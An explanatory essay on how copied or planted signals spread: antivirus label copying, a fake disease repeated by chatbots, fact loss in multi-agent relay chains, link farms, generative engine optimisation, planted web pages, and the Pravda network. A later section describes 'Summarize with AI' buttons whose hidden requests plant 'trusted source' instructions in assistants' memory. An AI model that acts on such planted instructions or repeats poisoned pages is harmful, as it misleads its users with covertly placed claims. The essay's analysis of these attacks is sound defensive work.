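If engine A starts to flag 200 files, and engine B starts to flag 80 of the same files within a week of A, then A's influence on B is 80/200, or 0.4. By this measure, other engines had the most influence on AegisLab, F-Secure, Comodo and Arcabit. Ikarus had the most influence when labels changed from benign to malicious, but no single engine influenced all the others.

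B may have copied A, but Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the same score could arise if both used an outside blacklist and B was slower to update. It could also arise if VirusTotal sent both vendors the same file and B's analysts took longer over it. The measure also makes no allowance for how often B changes its labels, and an engine that changes them constantly will often happen to change one shortly after another engine does. AegisLab and F-Secure, two of the apparent followers, made more label changes than any other engines. When Zhu and colleagues ran a smaller test on Android files, all four apparent followers became leaders.

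A planted detection is better evidence of copying than timing data, because the experimenter knows where the detection started and that the file is harmless. Timing data cover far more files but show only that one change came before another. Later readers have not always kept this distinction. *Rank-1 Similarity Matrix Decomposition For Modeling Changes in Antivirus Consensus Through Time* (2022) describes a study that matches Zhu's and credits it with establishing that label copying is widespread, a stronger conclusion than Zhu and colleagues drew.

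Engines can also make the same mistake without sharing anything. Zhu and colleagues made 80 harmless programs and obfuscated them, scrambling the code to make it hard to read, as legitimate companies do to protect their software. About three quarters of the engines flagged at least some of these programs, and about a quarter flagged more than 70% of them. The likely reason is that many engines treat obfuscation itself as a sign of malware.

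### Five votes from one leader

VirusTotal users commonly turn its many labels into one verdict by setting a threshold for the number of detections. Of the 115 academic papers that Zhu and colleagues surveyed, 50 counted a file as malicious if a single engine flagged it. More recent work tends to use higher thresholds. *Enhancing Malware Fingerprinting* required four detections out of 71, and *MH-1M* (2025), which describes a large collection of Android apps, treats eight or more as a strong sign of malware.

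Suppose a company uses five antivirus engines and blocks a file only if all five flag it. Each engine, working alone, flags 2% of harmless files. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five flag a harmless file is 0.02⁵, or about three in a billion. Now suppose engine A does its own analysis and the other four copy every detection A makes. The company still sees five votes, but A's verdict alone decides whether a file is blocked, so the chance of blocking a harmless file rises to 2%.

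| What the other four engines do | Chance of blocking a harmless file | Chance of blocking malware |
|---|---|---|
| Always judge for themselves | 3 in a billion | 59% |
| Copy A's detections half the time | 1 in 740 | 73% |
| Always copy A's detections | 1 in 50 | 90% |

The middle row assumes that each follower decides separately whether to copy and otherwise does its own analysis. Even this partial copying makes a false block more than 400,000 times as likely as with independent engines. Copying also helps the rule catch more malware, so a company that checked only its detection rate would think the rule had improved. The earlier calculation with copied signals had the same false agreement, but here it triggers an automatic block.

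On VirusTotal, the 11 products that use BitDefender's engine could in principle pass a threshold of eight on their own, though they also use other technology, which makes this less certain. *ClarAVy* (2025), a tool that combines antivirus labels to name malware families, counts matching labels from related products as one vote. In the example above, the five engines would then share one vote and could not meet the threshold. But this only works for known relationships, and *ClarAVy* notes that some of the correlation between products remains poorly understood.

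Thresholds are still useful. Zhu and colleagues found that a threshold anywhere from 2 to 39 detections made the combined verdict much steadier from day to day than a threshold of one. A threshold below 15 worked well for ordinary files but not for obfuscated ones. For obfuscated files, the threshold had to be between about 45 and 55 for at least 95% of the flagged files to be real malware, and even then it caught only about half of the malware.

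### VirusTotal's 2016 rules

On 4 May 2016 VirusTotal changed the terms on which security companies could use its data. Under *Maintaining a healthy community* (2016), a company that wanted to receive antivirus results through VirusTotal's automated interface had to put its own scanner on the public site. New scanners also needed certification or independent reviews that followed the standards of AMTSO, an industry testing body. In the announcement, VirusTotal also reminded vendors of its existing rule against copying one another's detections without checking them.

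The change mainly targeted companies that took VirusTotal's data without contributing any. Reuters reported that older vendors had pressed for it and that newer ones, including SentinelOne, lost access. Executives on both sides said that some companies relied entirely on VirusTotal's database. Andreas Marx, who ran the testing firm AV-TEST, predicted that detection scores would drop at companies that lost access, which suggests that some of them depended heavily on other companies' verdicts. According to SecurityWeek's *Endpoint Security Wars*, at least four of the newer companies later joined AMTSO.

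The new requirements did little to address copying directly, since a vendor with a scanner on the site still received everyone else's results and could copy them. But outsiders could now compare the vendor's labels with its rivals', which made copying easier to detect, and VirusTotal said it would cut off companies that persistently broke its rules. Zhu and colleagues collected their data two years after the change and still found closely synchronised engines, but without a similar measurement from before 2016, it is impossible to tell whether copying had become less common.

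Reuters' sources had a different reason for thinking the problem had eased by 2015. After the attacks with doctored files, vendors had become less willing to accept a competitor's verdict and were spending more on catching false detections. VirusTotal now helps them catch these through a service called Monitor. VirusTotal's *Antivirus Partners* explains that software developers whose identity VirusTotal has verified can upload their clean files for regular scanning, and a vendor whose engine flags one receives the file and its owner's details. VirusTotal's *False positive* explains that the service cannot remove a vendor's detection, so developers outside the scheme have to dispute it with each vendor separately, even when several vendors have copied the same mistake.

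## False claims passed on by machine summaries

In early 2024 Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented an eye condition called bixonimania and posted a few descriptions of it online, including fake papers, to see whether chatbots would repeat them. Several did, and later that year a peer-reviewed journal article cited one of the fake papers. Antivirus vendors that copy a rival's verdict pass it on largely unchanged, but chatbots and agents rewrite what they read, usually shortening it, so they can drop a warning and keep the claim it applied to.

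### An invented eye condition

In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström explains that she invented the disease while teaching students where language models get their information, because she wanted an example they could follow from beginning to end. She gave it the signals she thought would make it credible, including a university, a named researcher and mentions in several places. Her effort was tiny compared with those of companies that write pages to win a place in AI answers. It consisted of two blog posts and two papers on a preprint server, where researchers post studies before peer review, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, which draws on an April 2026 report in Nature.

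Anyone who read the papers could have seen that they were fake. The lead author's name translates as "lying loser". The second paper, *Bixonimania* (2024), describes a trial on fifty "made-up individuals". It mentions skin types Q and Z, although the real scale runs from I to VI. Its "blue" light has wavelengths of 500 to 700 nanometres, most of which would look green, yellow or red. The listed funders include the Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation, named after a villain in *The Simpsons*.

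The abstract is easier to mistake for real research than the full text. It describes "fifty participants", reports a statistically significant result and calls for further study. It includes the odd skin types and wavelengths but not the words "made-up", so a person or program that read only the abstract would have missed the plainest warning.

Smithsonian magazine, citing Nature, dates the chatbots' answers to April 2024. Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", Google's Gemini wrote that it was "caused by excessive exposure to blue light", and ChatGPT helped users judge whether their symptoms matched. Perplexity gave a prevalence of one person in 90,000, according to La Nación (2026). The second preprint does not contain this figure. It may have come from another planted text, possibly the blog post titled "How many people suffer from Bixonimania?",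 or Perplexity's model may have generated it without a source.

These are individual answers from named products, without model versions, so they show that the chatbots could repeat the fake but not how often they did. Some of the questions mentioned bixonimania by name, which invites a chatbot to explain the term. When Osmanovic Thunström described only symptoms, the chatbots first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies. They suggested bixonimania only after she ruled out other causes and mentioned screens.

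It is also uncertain how information about the condition reached the chatbots. Osmanovic Thunström designed the experiment around Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages that developers use to train models. But the first blog post appeared on 16 March 2024, and training and releasing a model usually takes much longer than a few weeks, so an answer in April more likely came from a live web search. The first preprint appeared on 26 April, so Copilot must have relied on the blog posts unless it answered in the last days of the month.

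The scholarly citation is easier to trace. Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra published *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact*, a study of 250 patients with dark circles around the eyes, in the medical journal Cureus in November 2024. In their discussion, they call bixonimania "an emerging form of POM linked to blue light exposure" (POM, or periorbital melanosis, is the medical name for the dark circles). They cite the second preprint, and its title appears in their reference list, including the words "r-BS design".

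The claim became stronger when Banchhor and colleagues cited it. The preprint's abstract had called for further research on the mechanism, but they wrote that such research "is underway", which implies that other scientists were already working on it. The claim also moved from a preprint marked as not peer-reviewed to a peer-reviewed journal. Smithsonian magazine infers from the citation that Banchhor's team had not read the preprint. That seems likely, but there is no evidence of how they found it, and they may not have used a chatbot.

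Osmanovic Thunström believes the journal article then led chatbots to present the condition as real more confidently. That would be a feedback loop, but she doesn't describe testing chatbots before and after the article, and they were already presenting the condition as real seven months before it came out. The article did make checking harder, because someone who looked up the condition could now find two blog posts, two preprints and a journal article, all traceable to one team.

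Cureus retracted the article on 30 March 2026. On 10 April, three days after Nature's report, the preprint server withdrew *Bixonimania*, by Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep (2024), for "fabricated and non-authentic content". The preprint had been online for almost two years. Several chatbots began giving corrected answers after the report.

### What a summary leaves out

The easiest parts of a text to cut are often those that qualify a claim, such as a "may", a date, the sample size or the name of the person who made the claim, because the sentence still reads well without them. These details are metadata about the claim, and the next reader needs them to decide how far to trust it. That reader can't tell when a summariser has removed them, because the shortened sentence looks like one the author wrote without them.

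Small losses add up over many hops. If a claim survives each hop independently with probability p, it survives n hops with probability pⁿ. At p = 0.95, it has about a 60% chance of surviving ten hops. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) derives the same formula for a signal that passes through a series of unreliable steps.

In practice, losses at successive hops are not independent, partly because some claims are much more likely to survive than others. A summariser will nearly always keep the subject of a news story, but it may drop the margin of a vote at the first hop. Suppose half the claims in a text always survive and the other half survive each hop with probability 0.90. The average loss at the first hop is still 5%, but the results soon diverge from those of a model in which every claim has the same 5% chance of being lost at each hop.

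| Hops | Claims left if each survives a hop with probability 0.95 | Claims left if half always survive and half survive with probability 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 95% |
| 10 | 60% | 67% |
| 20 | 36% | 56% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 50% |

More of the second text survives, but the surviving part is a biased selection. If the fragile half consists of hedges and sources, all the main claims survive with almost none of the information a reader would need to question them. Hops depend on each other when the same model does every rewrite, because it will probably keep wording it has kept before. A single cut can also remove all the claims in a paragraph at once.

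### Texts that models rewrite again and again

Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, found that messages passed along a chain of AI agents lost information early and then stayed stable. They wrote a 195-word news article about a city's plan to renovate its libraries and marked 26 pieces of information in it, including names, dates, percentages, quotes and hedges. They gave the article to Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash and told it to share "the important parts" with the next AI agent. A fresh copy of the model then got only that message and the same instruction. Each chain continued this way for 100 steps, and they ran 100 chains.

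On average, 8.8 of the 26 items survived. A constant survival rate of 0.95 would have left almost nothing. Most losses came in the first 20 steps, after which the texts settled at about nine items. People's names, the place and other basic parts of the story survived best, while the evidence and hedges disappeared quickly. Asking the model at the end to present the story to a human reader restored almost none of the lost items.

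In related experiments, texts that began with very different levels of certainty drifted towards the same moderate confidence. When a text contained several political arguments, the strong ones remained while weaker but valid ones disappeared. Ghafouri and Ferrara also gave people either an original text or the version from the end of a chain. Readers of the final versions rated them more credible and polished but remembered fewer facts.

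The instruction explains some of this, because a model told to pass on the important parts must decide that other parts are unimportant. Few real messages go through 100 rewrites, so the early losses are more relevant to today's agents than the final count.

How much freedom the instruction gives also matters. Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, ran 1,800 chains of 50 steps each, starting from 20 human-written texts. They used six models: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, Mistral 7B, Mixtral 8x7B and two sizes of Llama 3. Depending on the chain, the models had to rephrase the text, take inspiration from it or continue it. Perez and colleagues measured toxicity, positivity, reading difficulty and length, and fitted a line to predict each property at the end of a chain from its value at the start:

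final value = I + s × initial value

If the slope s is 1 and the intercept I is 0, the chain preserves the property. If s is 0, every text ends at the same value. If s is between 0 and 1, repeating the chain moves the value toward I/(1−s), which Perez and colleagues call an attractor. With made-up values of I = 8 and s = 0.2, a text with a difficulty score of 20 would score 12 after one chain and 10.4 after a second, approaching 10.

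Texts converged most strongly on a common end point when models continued them, and least when models rephrased them. Results after one step were also a poor predictor of results after many steps. In one set of chains, Mistral 7B produced less toxic text than the smaller Llama 3 model at the first step, but after nine steps Llama's text was much less toxic. Perez and colleagues did not check whether the texts stayed true.

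*LLM as a Broken Telephone* (Mohamed, Geng and colleagues, 2025) tested whether facts are lost when models translate a text repeatedly. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B translated short documents from English into another language and back 100 times. Another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, broke each result into separate facts and compared them with the original. Llama kept most facts when the other language was French, German or Dutch, but lost far more with Thai. In the hardest set-up, each round went through French, Thai, Chinese and German in random order, and the two models shared the work. After ten rounds, or 50 translations, the score for factual accuracy had fallen to about 5%.

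In one chain, Llama repeatedly translated a British news item into Thai and back. The original was about a lorry driver who was fined after a load of slabs fell on a passing car. By the tenth round, a bus had been fined instead, and the car's value of £50,000 had become a $50,000 penalty. By the hundredth, a small car had been compensated after a collision with a rock and an explosion. Each version still reads like a short news report. If the original had named the driver, such errors could have been defamatory.

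Such distortion depends partly on settings. Mohamed and colleagues lowered Llama's temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses words, to almost zero. At that setting, accuracy in the French chains fell slightly in the first two rounds and then held steady. Stricter instructions also helped. The models were small even by 2025 standards, so their error rates are a poor guide to those of leading models now.

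### Errors passed between agents

Whether messages degrade as agents in a team pass them along depends on the model and the job. Zeng's *Faithful, Not Corrective* tested this in July 2026 with short work briefs, each containing twelve facts such as who was responsible for a task and when it was due. Each agent had to reissue the complete brief for the next one, for six hops. With a strong commercial model, at least 97.3% of the facts survived, and most of the loss came at the first hop. Adding an analysis task at every hop made the messages longer but hardly affected accuracy. With Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small model, only 61% to 82% of the facts survived, depending on the message format.

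The simplest protection was one extra instruction to include every fact and copy names and numbers exactly. With it, the strong model lost nothing in six hops. The small model also did best with this instruction. JSON, a format with labelled fields, helped the small model after the first hop. The model made many mistakes when it first put the brief into the fields, but it lost only about 5 percentage points over the next five hops, compared with 22 for ordinary prose. Zeng suggests that a fixed field gives each fact a stable place.

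Accurate copying also preserves errors. In chains run by the small model, Zeng replaced the name of one responsible person with a wrong but plausible one after the third hop. Three hops later, the wrong name remained in 83% to 100% of the chains, depending on the format. The other eleven facts showed no detectable damage. Nothing else in the brief implied the correct name, so no agent could have worked it out from the message alone. Zeng ran this test only on the small model, but a stronger model that copies more accurately would presumably also keep the wrong name.

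Zeng argues that large losses occur when agents transform a text rather than just relay it. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) supports this. It tested 19 models in April 2026 on long editing jobs in 52 professional fields, from software to music notation. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT 5.4, leading models at the time, had corrupted an average of 25% of a document's content after 20 interactions. The damage came from a few severe errors rather than an even loss of about 1.4% per interaction, so a user who checked one or two of the edits could easily have seen no problem.

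Agents also lose information when they have to work it out for themselves before passing it on. In *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (November 2026), agents explored artificial worlds with hidden rules and wrote notes for their successors. A program had generated the rules, so every statement in a note could be checked against them. All six models tested, from two providers, lost knowledge at the handover. A successor that reads such a note gets the earlier agent's conclusions, including the mistaken ones, without the observations behind them.

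A second agent that checks the message has the same difficulty if it sees only the message. It can find contradictions, but a wrong name or a missing hedge usually doesn't create one. A checker built on a similar model may also accept the first agent's mistakes, as Kim and colleagues found when they used models as judges. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* similarly concludes from a mathematical analysis that a chain helps only if its steps add new evidence, for example by retrieving a source or verifying a claim.

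*Reclaim Evaluation* (June 2026) examined what happens when an agent's memory keeps or discards the original evidence. An agent learned of a series of purchases one at a time and had to give the running total. The experimenters added $7 to the first subtotal. After each step, the agent's history was compressed to 200 characters, which held either the running total or the individual purchases. At the end, the agent had to correct the final total.

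Suppose the first two purchases cost $20 and $30, and the planted error makes the total $57. If the memory holds only the total, later agents can't tell from it that the answer should be $50, but if it holds the two prices, any of them can add the prices again. The tests used Llama 3.1 8B and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with up to eight purchases. Neither model produced wrong answers in otherwise identical chains without the planted error, so the paper attributes the spread of the error to the missing purchases, not to repeated compression.

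Keeping the evidence takes space. When the purchases no longer fit into 200 characters, the memory dropped the earliest first, including the one with the planted error. A link to the full record would take much less space, but would help only if a later agent opened it.

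## Search spam, from link farms to AI answers

AI agents usually find pages through a search engine, so a high ranking is one of the most valuable pieces of metadata a page can have. People have faked rankings for almost as long as search engines have existed. They do this with search spam, which is pages or links made to raise a ranking rather than to serve readers. Spammers used to target a list of results that a person would look through. Now an AI system often writes one answer from a few of the results, and a single planted page can change that answer.

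### A score computed from other people's links

Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, built their search engine around PageRank, a formula that estimates a page's quality from the links pointing to it. People who link to a page have usually looked at it, so each link works as a small recommendation. It counts for more if it comes from a page that many others recommend, and for less if that page links to a lot of places:

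PR(p) = (1 − d)/N + d × Σ PR(q)/L(q)

PR(p) is the score of page p, and N is the number of pages on the web. The sum runs over every page q that links to p, and L(q) is the number of links on q. The constant d is usually about 0.85. The formula describes someone who clicks on links at random but, 15% of the time, jumps to a random page instead. The score is roughly the share of time this person spends on page p.

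Every page gets a score of at least 0.15/N, even if no other page links to it, and it can pass most of that on through its own links. A spammer who creates many pages can therefore collect these amounts on one page. *Link Spam Alliances* (Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina, 2005) derives the best link farm for doing this, in which every supporting page links only to one target page and the target links back to all of them. With 100 supporting pages, the target's score T can be calculated in three steps.

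1. The target divides 0.85T equally among its 100 links, so each supporting page scores 0.15/N + 0.0085T.
2. Each supporting page has only one link and passes 85% of its score to the target. Together, the hundred pages pass on 12.75/N + 0.7225T.
3. The target adds its own minimum of 0.15/N, so T = 12.9/N + 0.7225T. Solving for T gives about 46.5/N.

That is about 310 times the score of a page that nobody links to. Much of the gain comes from the links back, because about 72% of the target's score returns to it on each round trip. The same loop multiplies the value of outside links by 1/(1 − 0.7225), or about 3.6. Spammers could get such links by posting on unmoderated message boards or getting listed in web directories.

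Two spammers can raise their scores further by cooperating. If their target pages stop linking back to the supporting pages and link only to each other, both scores nearly double without any new pages.

| Arrangement | Target's score, in multiples of 1/N | Compared with a page nobody links to |
|---|---|---|
| No links to the page | 0.15 | 1 |
| 100 pages link to it, with no links back | 12.9 | 86 times |
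| 100 pages exchange links with it | 46.5 | 310 times |
| Two farms of 100 pages, with the targets linked to each other | 86 | 573 times |

A link farm concentrates score on one page without adding to the total. The 101 pages of the single farm have a combined score of 101/N, the same as 101 average pages, but one page has nearly half of it. PageRank fails here because it counts each link as a separate person's recommendation and doesn't use information about who owns the pages. Search engines combine PageRank with other ranking methods, so a page with 310 times the score does not necessarily get 310 times as many visitors.

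### Countermeasures and how well they held

Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina had already proposed a defence, TrustRank, with Jan Pedersen in 2004. People choose a small set of reputable pages, and only these get a starting score. Other pages can get a score only through links. The hundred supporting pages in the farm above would then contribute nothing. But if the spammer obtained a link from a trusted page, the farm would still multiply that link's value by 3.6. Such defences therefore make links from reputable sites more valuable, and spammers have tried to get them by buying links, hacking sites or taking over old domains.

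The main search engines introduced the nofollow tag in 2005 to deal with links in blog comments. A site owner adds it to a link to tell search engines that the link is not a recommendation. Google's current spam policies also allow people to sell links for advertising if they mark them as "nofollow" or "sponsored". This relies on sellers to be honest, and those who sell links to raise rankings have no reason to mark them. In 2012 Google targeted unmarked links with Penguin, an update that lowered the ranking of sites with manufactured links. Since 2016 Penguin has run continuously and mostly ignores such links instead of demoting the whole site.

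Search companies publish little about these defences, so outsiders can't easily measure what any one of them achieved, but they can measure the spam that still gets through. For *Is Google Getting Worse?*, Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues (2024) repeatedly collected, from August 2022 to September 2023, the top 20 results for 7,392 searches such as "best headphones" and "best anvils". They used Bing, DuckDuckGo and Google, whose results they got through Startpage, a privacy service. For comparison, they ran the same searches on ChatNoir, a research search engine that ranks pages by their words alone. They counted pages with affiliate links, which earn the site a commission when a reader buys something, and classified the sites that appeared most often.

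| Search engine | Results with affiliate links | Spam among the most frequent sites |
|---|---|---|
| Google (through Startpage) | 29% | 9% |
| Bing | 42% | 23% |
| DuckDuckGo | 41% | 31% |
| ChatNoir | 18% | 3% |

Affiliate links appeared on only about 2% of pages in the large web collection that ChatNoir searches. Serious reviewers use affiliate links too, so having them does not make a page spam, but higher-ranked pages had more of them on average and more repetitive text. ChatNoir found fewer product reviews of any kind, and nobody writes spam for it, so its low figures don't make it a better search engine.

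Spam sites often vanished within two weeks of a Google update, but affiliate pages then slowly regained ground. Bing's most extreme pages lost almost 70% of their affiliate links between February and August 2023. Bevendorff and colleagues found that Google's results had improved somewhat over the year, although the text on the pages had become more repetitive in all three search engines. The study could not tell whether link farms had helped the spam sites, so it is better evidence about the overall contest between search engines and spammers than about PageRank. Google objected that the study covered only product reviews, as Confino (2024) reported in *It’s the worst quality results on Google I’ve seen*. The objection is fair when applied to claims about search in general, but many people now ask chatbots for product recommendations.

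### From a list of links to one answer

Someone who searches for headphones sees the name of each site and can skip a manufacturer's own ranking of the best models. A chatbot draws on some of the same pages but answers in its own words, so even if it links to its sources, a reader has less reason to open them. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested six chatbots on fresh news and found that most relied on secondary or derivative sources even when they answered correctly.

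Companies soon began changing their pages so that AI answers would cite them more, a practice called generative engine optimisation, or GEO. Aggarwal and colleagues named it in *GEO* (2023), where they rewrote web pages in several ways and measured how much of an AI system's answer drew on each page. Effective changes included adding statistics, citations and references to authorities. The best methods made a page up to 40% more visible, though how well a method worked depended on the subject. The researchers also got promising results on a commercial AI search engine with millions of users.

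Those changes can make a page more useful, but they are also easy to fake. Someone can invent a statistic as quickly as they can look one up, and a model that favours pages with statistics will favour them whether the statistics are real or invented. Bixonimania gained its credibility in a similar way.

Later methods learn which texts an engine tends to use instead of relying on guesses. AutoGEO, the system in *What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively* (2025), turns these tendencies into rules and rewrites pages to follow them. On three datasets, it outperformed both earlier methods and adversarial ones designed to trick the model, without making the answers less useful. Honest publishers therefore seem to have little need for tricks, but dishonest publishers can use the same rules to make false pages more likely to be used.

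*Query Implied Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) explains that these experiments usually fix in advance which pages the AI system reads. That isolates the effect of the rewriting, but on the real web a page has to rank well enough for the system to retrieve it at all. *Diagnosing and Repairing Citation Failures in Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) criticises earlier work for ignoring technical failures, such as page code that an engine can't read properly and text that doesn't fit into the model's context. A 40% gain in a laboratory is therefore a poor guide to what a company would gain by paying for this kind of rewriting. Companies in the same industry also can't all gain at once, because an answer has limited room and a larger share for one page leaves less for the others.

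### Planted pages in 2026

Thomas Germain, a technology reporter at the BBC, tested the whole process, including retrieval, with one page on his personal website. Lily Ray, a search optimisation expert, had told him that companies were getting chatbots to repeat their claims by publishing blog posts. He wrote an article titled "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs", ranked himself first and cited a contest in South Dakota that never happened. He also listed real reporters, who had given permission, and people he had made up. According to Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026), the article took 20 minutes to write. Within a day, Google's Gemini, the AI Overviews at the top of Google's search results and ChatGPT repeated its claims, but Anthropic's Claude did not.

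In Scientific American's interview with Germain, *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, the host tested a second page he had planted, about traffic police who are good at hula-hooping. Google's AI Overview described Sergeant Danny Chen of Portland, who doesn't exist. By then, the BBC had published its story and Germain had asked the companies about the problem.

Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider tried to copy the trick by publishing a page that put herself first in a later contest, but a chatbot still named Germain as champion. Germain thinks his claim had more support by then because his BBC article and several blog posts had repeated it, even though the BBC article said it was false. If he is right, the articles exposing the fake strengthened it, much as copies of the nonexistent package react-codeshift made that name look real. But this is his guess about one failed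 attempt, and Google's and OpenAI's systems could have ignored Notopoulos's page for other reasons.

Nobody else had written about hot-dog contests for technology reporters, so Germain's test shows that a chatbot may rely on a single page when no others cover the subject. It doesn't show that one blog post could change an answer about a widely covered subject, such as the best phone. Germain also found commercial examples, including a review of a medical product that drew on a company's fake study. He mentioned research in which ChatGPT, when asked for the best product of some kind, cited a company's ranking of itself in about 44% of cases.

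On 15 March 2026, Chinese state television's annual consumer-rights programme reported on firms that sell places in chatbots' answers. To demonstrate the practice, an industry insider invented a smart wristband, the Apollo-9, and promoted it with the Liqing GEO Optimization System, software that anyone could buy on a Chinese shopping site (China Media Project, 2026). The software produced more than ten fake articles about the wristband. Within days, two AI models ranked it highly despite its impossible specifications, according to Caixin Global's *How Gamed AI Answers Can Lead Investors Astray* (2026).

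The method resembled a link farm's. One person produced a dozen texts, and the models apparently treated them as a dozen separate opinions. A shopper who asked for a good wristband might then have seen the Apollo-9, which does not exist, ahead of real products.

The evidence for the wider trade is weaker than the amount of coverage suggests. CGTN (2026) belongs to the broadcasting group that made the programme, and Cheng (2026), in *Experts raise alarm on AI data poisoning*, and Lv, in *China's Annual CCTV Consumer Rights Show Uncovers AI Ad Tricks*, also retell the programme's account. None of them is an independent source for what happened to the wristband. City News Service's *Faked Data Fools AI* (2026) reports that several firms told the programme's reporters they could place a client's products in AI answers for a fee. Firms that sell this service have a strong reason to exaggerate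 how well it works, so their statements are good evidence that the trade exists but weak evidence of its results.

### Instructions planted in an assistant's memory

Some companies have tried to get around ranking by putting a recommendation into the user's AI assistant, which Microsoft (2026) calls AI recommendation poisoning. A "Summarize with AI" button on a web page opens an assistant such as Copilot or ChatGPT through a web address that contains a prewritten request. The request is to summarize the page and to remember the company "as a trusted source". If the assistant stores that instruction, it may favour the company weeks later in a conversation about something else.

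This technique changes one person's saved preferences, whereas search spam changes a public ranking that other people can look up and complain about. The assistant then has what looks like the user's own instruction, though the user who clicked the button probably didn't read the long address behind it.

Microsoft's researchers found 50 such requests in 60 days of email traffic. They came from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including finance and health. All the companies were real businesses, and one sold security products. Many had probably used free tools that make the buttons easy to add to a website, such as the npm package CiteMET. The count is probably low because it leaves out buttons whose links never appeared in that email traffic.

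However, this is a count of attempts. Microsoft showed that the technique could make an assistant remember a website as a trusted source, but did not report how many users' assistants had stored such an instruction or recommended a company because of it. It said that success varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour reported in Copilot. An AI-generated summary in OECD's *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026) confused requests with companies, giving Microsoft's findings as "Over 50 companies across 14 industries".

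### The Pravda network

The largest suspected campaign to influence chatbots is the Pravda network, a group of websites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin commentators in many languages. The French government agency Viginum exposed the network in February 2024, and it published more than 3.6 million articles that year, according to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026). The sites have few readers. The Decoder cites traffic data that gave one of them fewer than 1,000 visitors a day. The American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, therefore suspected that the network was publishing for language models and called the tactic "LLM grooming", as Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reported.

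NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten leading chatbots in early 2025 on 15 false stories from the network. The chatbots repeated the false claim in 33.55% of answers, debunked it in 48.22% and gave no real answer in 18.22%, according to Techdirt's *Automated ‘Pravda’ Propaganda Network Retooled To Embed Pro-Russian Narratives*. Many later articles cite the figure as one third, usually omitting that the questions came from the network's own stories.

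Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, got a much lower figure. On 22 April 2025 they put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok. Five came from NewsGuard, three concerned well-known false claims that major news outlets had debunked, and five concerned details that appeared only in Pravda stories. They asked each chatbot every question four times in Manchester and four times in Bern, which gave 416 answers. Of these, 21 (5%) supported the false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Four answers used a Pravda link to support a false claim.

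Alyukov and colleagues criticise NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions, for choosing obscure ones designed to get past the chatbots' safeguards, and for counting some answers as repetition when the chatbot had flagged the claim as disinformation. The first criticism is hard to dispute, and nobody can settle the third without the full set of questions. NewsGuard did have a separate category for debunking, so the disagreement must be about how it classified answers that both repeated a claim and flagged it.

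The lower figure also has problems. Its 416 answers come from only 13 questions, and most chatbots answered the same question the same way nearly every time, so the sample contains much less information than its size suggests. The average also hides large differences between products. Almost all the Pravda citations came from Copilot, which gave 104 of the answers and cited the network in roughly three in ten of them. Gemini cited it much less but supported false claims most often, in 13.5% of its answers. When chatbots cited a Pravda site without endorsing its claim, they usually cautioned that the claim was unverified, but about a third of these answers presented the site as one side of "conflicting reports". Only one explicitly identified it as a source of disinformation.

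Newer tests don't settle the matter. In November 2025, a small test by UTS, an Australian university, found that ChatGPT and Copilot rejected two of the false stories NewsGuard had identified and linked to fact-checkers (UTS 2025). Its author called the test anecdotal. *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026), from the Washington think tank FDD, found "state-aligned propaganda" in 57% of answers, with Pravda among the most common sources. But its definition of such propaganda includes Al Jazeera and Turkey's Anadolu Agency, and a chatbot can cite an outlet without repeating a false claim. The result suggests that chatbots were still retrieving Pravda pages a year after NewsGuard's warning.

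All these tests examined chatbots' answers, which can draw on a live web search. "Grooming" in the stricter sense means getting false claims into the data that developers use to train models, where they are harder to remove. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) looked for such claims in the web archive Common Crawl. It found 37 English-language Pravda pages up to November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. The rise is steep, but each monthly release of the archive contains around two billion items.

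An archived page doesn't always affect a model. DFRLab gave an older Meta model, Llama 3.1 405B, the first sentence of an article by the Russian broadcaster RT about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine, and the model completed the article almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times. In the same test, the model didn't reproduce material from another Russian campaign, Doppelgänger, although the archive had nearly 10,000 pages from one of its sites. DFRLab couldn't test Pravda itself, because most of its pages are newer than the model. It still writes that the network's pages will "almost certainly" skew future answers, a stronger claim than its Doppelgänger result supports. Developers filter and deduplicate web data before training, and copies of the same story may be among the first things they remove.

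### Data voids

Alyukov and colleagues attribute their results to data voids, subjects that few reliable sources cover. Researchers first used the term for search engines. A search on such a subject still returns results, and a chatbot that has to answer from them will use whatever it finds. In the study, almost all the Pravda citations came from the narrow questions. Alyukov and colleagues argue that if the network had successfully groomed the models, its sites should also have appeared in answers to broader questions.

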